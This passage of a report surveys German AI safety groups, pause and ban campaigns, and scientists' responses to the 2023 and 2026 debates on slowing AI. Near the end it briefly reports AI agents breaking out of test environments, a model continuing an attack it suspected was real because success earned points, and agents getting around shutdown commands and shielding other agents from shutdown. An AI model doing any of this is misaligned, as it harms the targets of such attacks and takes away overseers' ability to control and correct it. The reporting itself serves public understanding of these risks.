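AI Safety Aachen, also a student initiative, offers study programmes, hackathons and discussions, and its members help one another plan careers in the field. Its Meetup group has 47 members. AI Safety Würzburg describes its purpose in almost the same words, so one group probably borrowed from the other or both used a common template. The activities of the Würzburg group and of a group in Tübingen are less well documented than their aims. In Bonn, a research institute, the Lamarr Institute, hosts the *AI Safety Reading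 Group* (2026), which met in May to discuss an Anthropic paper on automated safety research. There may well be other groups.

These groups had no national organisation until January 2026, when Jessica Pu Wang founded Safe AI Germany, or SAIGE. Wang is a mathematician who had worked on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. She first paid for SAIGE herself, then appealed for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund, where she had the minimum target lowered from $50,000 to $5,000. According to her comments there, SAIGE had a second full-time worker by late 2026. Wang also received a fellowship from the Foresight Institute, whose *Jessica Pu Wang* mentions plans for a residential programme in Berlin.

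SAIGE's main programme is a three-month online incubator in which mentors supervise research projects. The incubator grew out of a programme that AI Safety Saarland developed. SAIGE received 69 applications to mentor in the first round and accepted 22. It also advises professionals who want to change careers and helps new local groups get started. The Frankfurt group held its first meeting, *AI Safety Meetup (for professionals, researchers, students and curious minds)*, in a café.

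Wang justifies all this by arguing that Germany trains many scientists and engineers but sends almost none of them into AI safety. The first claim is easy to support, since 35 percent of German master's degrees are in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with an EU average of 25 percent. SAIGE offers no count to support the second. It also calls Germany the "ultimate swing vote" on the AI Act, which overstates the country's influence, because the German government could not have blocked the law alone.

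SAIGE is more candid about how it might fail. Participants could finish the incubator, find no work in AI safety and return to ordinary technology jobs, which would waste the money. The German language is another obstacle, because *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, and many engineers associate it with factory inspections or data protection. SAIGE therefore plans to describe the problem in terms of reliability engineering, which German engineers already respect. Its early reports give the number of applications and registrations, including nearly 300 for the launch event. These figures show interest, but a better measure of success would be how many participants still work on AI safety a few years later.

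### The campaigns for a ban

PauseAI is an international citizens' movement. It wants to pause development of the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards exist, but says it does not want to stop AI permanently (PauseAI Global, 2026). In May 2024, PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries, including Germany.

PauseAI's German branch relies on volunteers. Lobbyregister's *PauseAI Germany* (2026) lists 101 members and seven people who lobby, with no donations, membership fees or lobbying costs in 2025. The group wants a ban on developing superintelligence under international law, which governments could lift only if scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. It also wants an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve training runs, and independent testers to examine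 systems before release.

ControlAI is a non-profit organisation that tries to persuade politicians in individual meetings. Its entry in the Lobbyregister (2026) lists a Washington address and a single large donor, Secure Future Research, which gave between €110,001 and €120,000 for general purposes in 2025. ControlAI declared no spending on German lobbying that year. Its representative in Germany is Balde, a freelance adviser. According to Lobbyregister's *Amir Benjamin Balde* (2026), he contacts members of the Bundestag, their staff and ministry officials to inform them about the risks of superintelligence, and puts them in touch with experts.

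In March 2026 ControlAI (2026) reported that, with one staff member in each country, it had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Germany and Canada combined, twice as many as two months earlier. It also said that about half the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. The German results look much weaker, as ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany lists one supporter, the politician Matthias David Mieves. At the British rate, even twenty German briefings would have produced about ten supporters. The campaign is young, and some politicians may agree in private. But ControlAI does not seem to have adapted its material with much care, since the German statement calls on Canada to negotiate a ban and invites members of the House of Lords to sign.

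KIRA shares the campaigners' concern about loss of control but proposes very different policies. The institute it proposed would only research and advise, whereas the authority PauseAI wants could stop a training run. They disagree more sharply over computing capacity, because KIRA's most ambitious strategy includes German frontier models, which PauseAI wants an international body to approve first.

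KIRA and ControlAI disagree largely about what a country like Germany can achieve. KIRA assumes that AI development will continue and wants Germany to understand it and have some bargaining power. ControlAI thinks that a coalition of countries, including middle powers, could enforce a ban through inspections and sanctions, as governments have done with nuclear weapons. That would be difficult without the United States and China, where most frontier models are developed. The two approaches are partly compatible, because any authority that licensed training runs would need people able to test models, and KIRA's institute would employ such people.

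### Who is connected to whom?

Some people work in both the training groups and the campaigns. Simon Skade, who leads PauseAI Germany with Benjamin Schmidt, was also on SAIGE's list of speakers. Wang described him there as an independent researcher supported by the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the Effective Altruism Funds. Evander Hammer, one of PauseAI's seven lobbyists, had worked on AI safety courses and training camps in Germany and publicly backed SAIGE's appeal for money.

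Manon Kempermann is the clearest example of someone who has combined student organising with research. She founded AI Safety Saarland and led SAIGE's incubator. She has worked on a thesis at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems about testing AI agents for misaligned behaviour, and in 2026 she presented a paper in Paris on evaluating the safety of language models.

The groups' links to effective altruism are just as open. SAIGE's advisers include the directors of the movement's British and Swiss organisations. Another adviser founded AI Safety Aachen, helps organise the city's effective altruism group and once held a community-building grant from Open Philanthropy. AI Safety Berlin expressly welcomed members of the local effective altruism group in its invitation to the *AI Futures Forum*, a day of short talks and discussions. The network held the event with BlueDot Impact, which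 also helped launch SAIGE.

KIRA's documented connection is looser. Fox was a guest speaker at the *Europe 2031* evening, but is not necessarily a member. None of KIRA's named donors appears among the funders that SAIGE, PauseAI Germany or ControlAI disclose.

### Does effective altruism have too much influence?

Critics of effective altruism often say that it draws attention to speculative disasters and away from harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by software. Some also object that a few wealthy donors pay for much of the research, training and advice, which can make the views of a small group look like a broad consensus. Defenders answer that governments can deal with present and future harms at once, and that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton came to worry about AI independently of the movement.

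In Germany, DFKI researchers made a similar complaint about priorities when they called for a broader safety institute, though they were objecting to a narrow remit and not to effective altruism. The criticism does not fit the student groups especially well either. The panel in Saarbrücken debated a law already in force, and one of its speakers works on privacy. On the public record, money is a weak explanation for influence in Germany too, since PauseAI Germany declared no funding and SAIGE began on its founder's savings or income.

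Von Schnurbein distinguishes between effective altruism as an ethical theory and as a social movement. Somebody can accept the argument for working on AI risk and still dislike how the movement recruits. SAIGE planned to interview applicants for its incubator on "value alignment" as well as technical ability, because it does not want to train people who then go back to building more powerful AI. But a programme that selects people partly for their values will face fewer objections to its own assumptions. Many of the supporters who vouched for SAIGE on Manifund also already knew Wang, as several of them said.

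Being open about funding and any ties to effective altruism would easily answer part of the criticism. PauseAI and ControlAI have to disclose their donors because they lobby, but a discussion network does not. AI Safety Berlin's announcements for the *Europe 2031* evening and for Balde's talk mention neither effective altruism nor who pays for the events, though a newcomer might reasonably want to know about both.

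## How did scientists in Germany answer the 2023 warnings of extinction, and what do they say now?

Scientists in Germany disagreed about both of the public warnings about AI that appeared in spring 2023. A few signed, while others replied that the warnings distracted from harms AI was already causing, or that Europe's real problem was too little AI research of its own. By September 2026, researchers who were asked about slowing AI development broadly accepted that the risks were real and wanted more regulation and testing, but doubted that anyone could quantify the danger.

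### The two warnings and who signed them

The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, on 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that everybody followed them. The signatories also wanted new regulators, monitoring of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

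In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, followed with its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make it easier to talk about the most severe risks and to show how many experts took them seriously.

The letter proposes a six-month pause, while the statement only ranks the danger of extinction, so a person could consistently sign either one without the other. The letter mentions propaganda and mass unemployment but never uses the word "extinction", and someone could sign it over those concerns without believing that AI might wipe out humanity. People who do believe this may think six months is far too short to matter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement, which required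 nothing of their companies.

At least four people with posts in Germany signed it too. Frank Hutter is a professor of machine learning at the University of Freiburg, where he headed the local unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Paul Rainey worked at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, Martin Lercher was a professor at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, and Götz Neuneck was co-chair of the Federation of German Scientists. Of the four, the Center classed only Hutter as an AI scientist. Germans working abroad also signed, including Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief based in Vienna, and Berndt Müller, a physicist at Duke University in the United States. The list includes posts but not nationalities, so a count of the Germans on it would be unreliable.

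The pause letter's total of 31,810 signatures is even less useful for judging German opinion, because it has no breakdown by country. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's open letter calling for a pause* (2023) that pranksters or opponents had added some false names early on, and that not every signatory agreed with the whole text. The Center for AI Safety checked its signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

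### The arguments of 2023

Hutter's signature commits him only to that one sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, argued in the press release that it is not too early to set up institutions for AI, since hardly anybody was thinking about pandemics before Covid-19. This argument does not require extinction to be likely. If preparation takes years and the damage cannot be undone, anybody who waits for proof will be too late. But the same reasoning would justify preparing for almost any imaginable disaster, so its supporters need evidence that AI could cause extinction.

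Urs Gasser, who holds a chair in public policy and technology governance at the Technical University of Munich, rejected the pause letter within two weeks. In TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), he conceded that probably nobody knows how to train very powerful AI so that it is always reliable, honest and harmless, but he didn't think a pause would help, because nobody could enforce it worldwide or put the new rules in place within six months.

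Gasser's larger complaint was that the signatories worried about the successors of GPT-4 when ChatGPT was already reproducing misinformation and bias on a large scale. He said they also distracted from tools that governments and companies could use at once, such as the American standards institute NIST's 70-page guideline on detecting bias. He wanted independent audits, which he compared to car inspections, and bans on some uses, such as autonomous weapons.

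The letter's signatories also asked for audits, regulators and liability rules. Gasser disagreed with them mainly about the pause and whether current or future systems should come first. Hendrycks, like the defenders of effective altruism, thought governments had to deal with both. Gasser's worry was reasonable because politicians have limited time, but the AI Act offers some evidence against it, since lawmakers kept the strict rules for software that sorts job applications and added duties for the most capable models.

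The German parliament took up the letter within two months. On 24 May 2023 the Bundestag's Committee for Digital Affairs held a hearing on generative AI. The committee sent the experts 18 questions. In the tenth, it asked how far they shared the letter's concerns and whether they considered its demands reasonable. The others were on more familiar topics, such as jobs, labels for AI-generated content, the protection of minors and dependence on foreign models.

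Philipp Hacker, the law professor who later predicted the two-tier compromise on the AI Act, was one of the experts. In *Expert Testimony on Generative AI*, Hacker (2023) named six issues as most urgent: data protection, discrimination, the quality of data and output, content moderation, environmental sustainability and civil liability. For the longer term he added job market upheaval and malicious use, but he did not list extinction or loss of control.

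Hacker supported some minimum rules for all foundation models. But he objected that Parliament's draft of the AI Act would make developers assess "hypothetical risks that may never materialize", and he wanted risk management tied to concrete uses. That approach suits a system that screens job applicants, because an inspector can examine how it affects them. It suits the fears behind the extinction statement much less well, because a model that pursued its own aims would be dangerous in many uses at once.

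A third group argued that heavy regulation would make AI less safe. On 28 April 2023 LAION, a non-profit association that promotes open AI research, sent an open letter to about nine members of the European Parliament. The letter's supporters included the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. According to Hahn's *Top researchers on the AI Act*, they accepted regulation in principle but feared that broad rules for general-purpose AI would stifle open-source work.

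Outsiders can search a model for faults much more thoroughly if they can see its code, its training data and the trained model itself. LAION's researchers also hoped to build an open model that would check other models for dangers. For this, their open letter asked for public supercomputers in Europe with up to 100,000 AI chips. These machines would train the kind of larger models that another open letter asked labs to stop training. Christoph Schuhmann, a co-founder of LAION, estimated that 25,000 chips would cost about €2 billion.

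Openness works best against faults that people can fix once they find them. It works less well when the danger lies in what the model can do, because anybody can download an open model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Heise's editors raised a different doubt, citing Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software. It had a severe security flaw that went unnoticed for years even though anybody could read the code.

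Schuhmann also blamed the Future of Life Institute for the vague category of general-purpose AI, which he traced to Max Tegmark, a founder of the institute. KIRA wanted the Act to cover this category. But the camps overlapped. ELLIS backed LAION's letter a month before Hutter, the head of its Freiburg unit, signed the extinction statement. A researcher can hold both views, for example by wanting public laboratories to study the most dangerous models.

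Schölkopf himself objected that people were making too much of the technology. He told heise that the debate was too heated and that terms such as "god-like AI" did not help anybody understand what was at stake. He pointed out that most large models were still transformers, a design that had been around for five years, and said the essential question was how large and varied the training data was. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen University, was still sceptical in August 2025. He warned of an American AI bubble because language models were falling short of expectations, according to JARA's *Disillusionment in the US*.

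A familiar design is not very reassuring, though, because developers can make the same kind of model far more capable with more data and different training. By summer 2026, AI agents had broken into real computer systems during tests, which makes it hard to argue that they are too limited to be dangerous. The break-ins do not show that AI could wipe out humanity, and a person who accepts that the agents are dangerous may still reasonably doubt that.

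Some of the country's best-known AI researchers were more worried about Germany's position. In late September 2023, the holders of Alexander von Humboldt professorships in AI, awards that bring leading researchers to German universities, met in Aachen and unanimously approved seven recommendations to the federal government. According to FAU's *AI recommendations for the German government* (2023), they asked for funding across a broad range of AI research and said that expanding existing computing infrastructure would not be enough. Hoos told FAU he hoped the advice would help Germany "to avoid slipping further behind China and the USA". People with that worry have little reason to support a pause unless the leading countries also pause.

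### What does an argument for extinction take for granted?

ITAS, the institute for technology assessment in Karlsruhe, studied the fear of extinction in a project that the federal research ministry funded in 2024 and 2025. A team led by Reinhard Heil asked whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. The team included Jascha Bareis, who had criticised "mandatory self-regulation" in 2023.

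ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* sets out three steps. The team would first collect and sort the arguments in the literature, including the stories and visions that give them meaning. It would then run a Delphi survey, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Finally, it would use interviews to relate the results to Germany.

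The literature review *AI going rogue?* appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026. It is an integrative narrative review, which interprets and connects writings from different fields rather than pooling measurements into a single estimate. It looks for the tacit assumptions that arguments about existential risk depend on. This method can expose a gap in an argument, but it cannot show how probable extinction is.

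The usual argument does need several assumptions, and it fails if any one of them is false. Developers must be able to build systems that plan over long periods. The systems' goals must differ from what people want, and people must fail to notice this or fail to switch the systems off in time. The resulting loss of control must end in extinction rather than a lesser disaster.

Defenders of the warnings can reply that they often state their assumptions openly. For example, the pause letter cites Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which divides the argument into six premises and gives a probability for each. Defenders can also argue that the reassuring view has unstated assumptions, such as that a company under commercial pressure will shut down a profitable system as soon as problems appear.

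The Karlsruhe team also studied rhetoric, and gave a conference talk called *Hyping Up AI Beyond Human Controllability?* Exaggerating AI's powers can help to sell it, but a warning may be true or false whatever a company's reasons for spreading it. This became important when the companies themselves began asking for a slowdown.

### The debate of 2026

The pause letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, calling for a ban on superintelligence that would be lifted on the same two conditions PauseAI Germany uses. It has collected 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

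A series of security incidents in summer 2026 revived the debate in Germany. On 25 August three researchers discussed them at a press briefing, recorded in Science Media Center Germany's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). Kersting wanted to avoid both euphoria and alarmism. He disliked reports of AI "breaking out", because the phrase suggests that a system knows it is locked in, and he said that safeguards in many of these tests had been very weak. He also reminded the journalists that AI companies preparing to sell shares have a financial interest.

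Jonas Geiping, who leads an AI safety research group in Tübingen, offered an explanation that Kersting's points do not rule out. Developers now train models much more by rewarding them for completing tasks, which may lead the models to prioritize finishing a task over respecting its limits. He described a log published by the British AI safety institute in which a model wrote that its surroundings looked like the real internet, then continued its attack because success would earn points. Weak safeguards explain how a model could get out, but not why it continued its attack after noting that the target might be real.

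Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI at the University of Hamburg, thought the added risk came from combining capable models with internet access and thousands of tools. She also raised the harms that Gasser had worried about in 2023. Even the best models still show gender bias, she said, and safety filters are more likely to wrongly block requests that mention certain groups. Kersting asked whether anyone had measured an increase in risk, and wondered whether some of these problems might be getting better.

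In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development in a blog post, partly because of an autonomous AI attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He proposed giving outside teams largely unrestricted access to the leading American companies' development and testing. He also wanted democratic countries to agree on common rules, which would be voluntary at first and perhaps include certificates for models with dangerous abilities. Governments would then coordinate the pace of development worldwide and possibly halt it if risks appeared. OpenAI and Google agreed with much of this.

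Unlike the pause letter, Amodei's plan has no fixed length and no threshold such as GPT-4. It also allows for export controls on AI chips, so that authoritarian states cannot overtake everyone else in the meantime.

On 14 September the Science Media Center published responses from nine researchers in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, by Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026). The nine included Kersting, Geiping, Hoos and two lawyers, Silja Vöneky and Matthias Kettemann. According to the centre's summary, the researchers found sensible ideas in the proposals but wanted them worked out in detail, checked and connected with existing regulation. They considered the risks real but almost impossible to quantify.

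Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety at the University of Stuttgart, supported the direction of Amodei's plan but doubted that it would work. The plan depended on the United States extending its lead over China, and Hagendorff thought a national arms race conflicted with a coordinated slowdown. Gasser had objected in 2023 that nobody could enforce a worldwide pause. Hagendorff made the more specific objection that the plan itself gave countries a reason to resist one.

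Hagendorff expects people to lose control gradually, by handing over decisions to systems whose output nobody checks in detail any more, until they lack the time and the technical means to take those decisions back. He thinks this will probably happen through a chain of small incidents, and he considers a sudden takeover unlikely. He noted that in experiments, agents already get around shutdown commands and protect other agents from being switched off.

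But he dismissed the claim that AI has a ten percent chance of wiping out humanity as *Scheinpräzision*, or false precision, because no method or data leads to that figure. His objection also applies to Carlsmith's estimates, which are personal judgements, but not to the extinction statement, which contains no number. Even without a number, a government deciding how much to spend on the risk has to guess at least roughly how large it is.

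Hagendorff also complained that Germany does not have a single professorship for AI safety in the narrow sense. The word "narrow" matters because a broader definition could include Lauscher's chair in trustworthy AI. Still, Hagendorff's complaint supports SAIGE's argument that the country trains too few people for this work, and it leaves open who would staff the independent checks that he and Amodei want.

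*Debatte über KI-Pause* (2026), from heise online, described other reactions as mixed, and its headline quoted a complaint that every commercial kitchen in Germany has stricter controls. *Sozialethiker Nass kritisiert Vorschlag zur KI-Verlangsamung* (2026) reported that the social ethicist Elmar Nass saw little sense in slowing AI down. Kettemann argued in *Wie kann die KI-Entwicklung sicherer werden* that the AI companies could provide much of the answer. Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, who heads the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, told the companies to open their closed systems, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Experten fordern Kurswechsel von KI-Konzernen*. LAION's supporters had defended openness in similar terms three years earlier.

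Many commentators distrusted the companies' motives. In *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, an article in the newspaper taz, Lagozinski (2026) wrote that experts did not think the companies were acting out of altruism. The Science Media Center noted that companies can use such warnings to advertise their models and to protect themselves against the consequences of future accidents. Strict rules can also burden a small competitor more than a large company with a legal department. These are good reasons to have outsiders check what the companies report, and Amodei's first step would make that easier. The German public seems less divided than the experts, since a large majority supported slowing AI development in a poll reported in *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026).

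Kersting's views are documented in both 2023 and 2026, and he has not clearly changed his mind. The LAION letter he signed accepted regulation but warned against too much of it, and in August 2026 he said that whether AI's harms or benefits win out depends partly on how people regulate it. Hoos's documented comments from 2023 and 2025 are about research funding and the limits of language models, so they don't show a change of mind about extinction either.

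Journalists also question the same few people repeatedly. Hoos and Kersting were on the panel for Science Media Center Germany's *AGI und Alignment* (2023), and Hoos and Hagendorff were on the panel for its *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025). All three were among the nine in September 2026. Their views may differ from those of the many AI researchers in Germany whom reporters rarely call.
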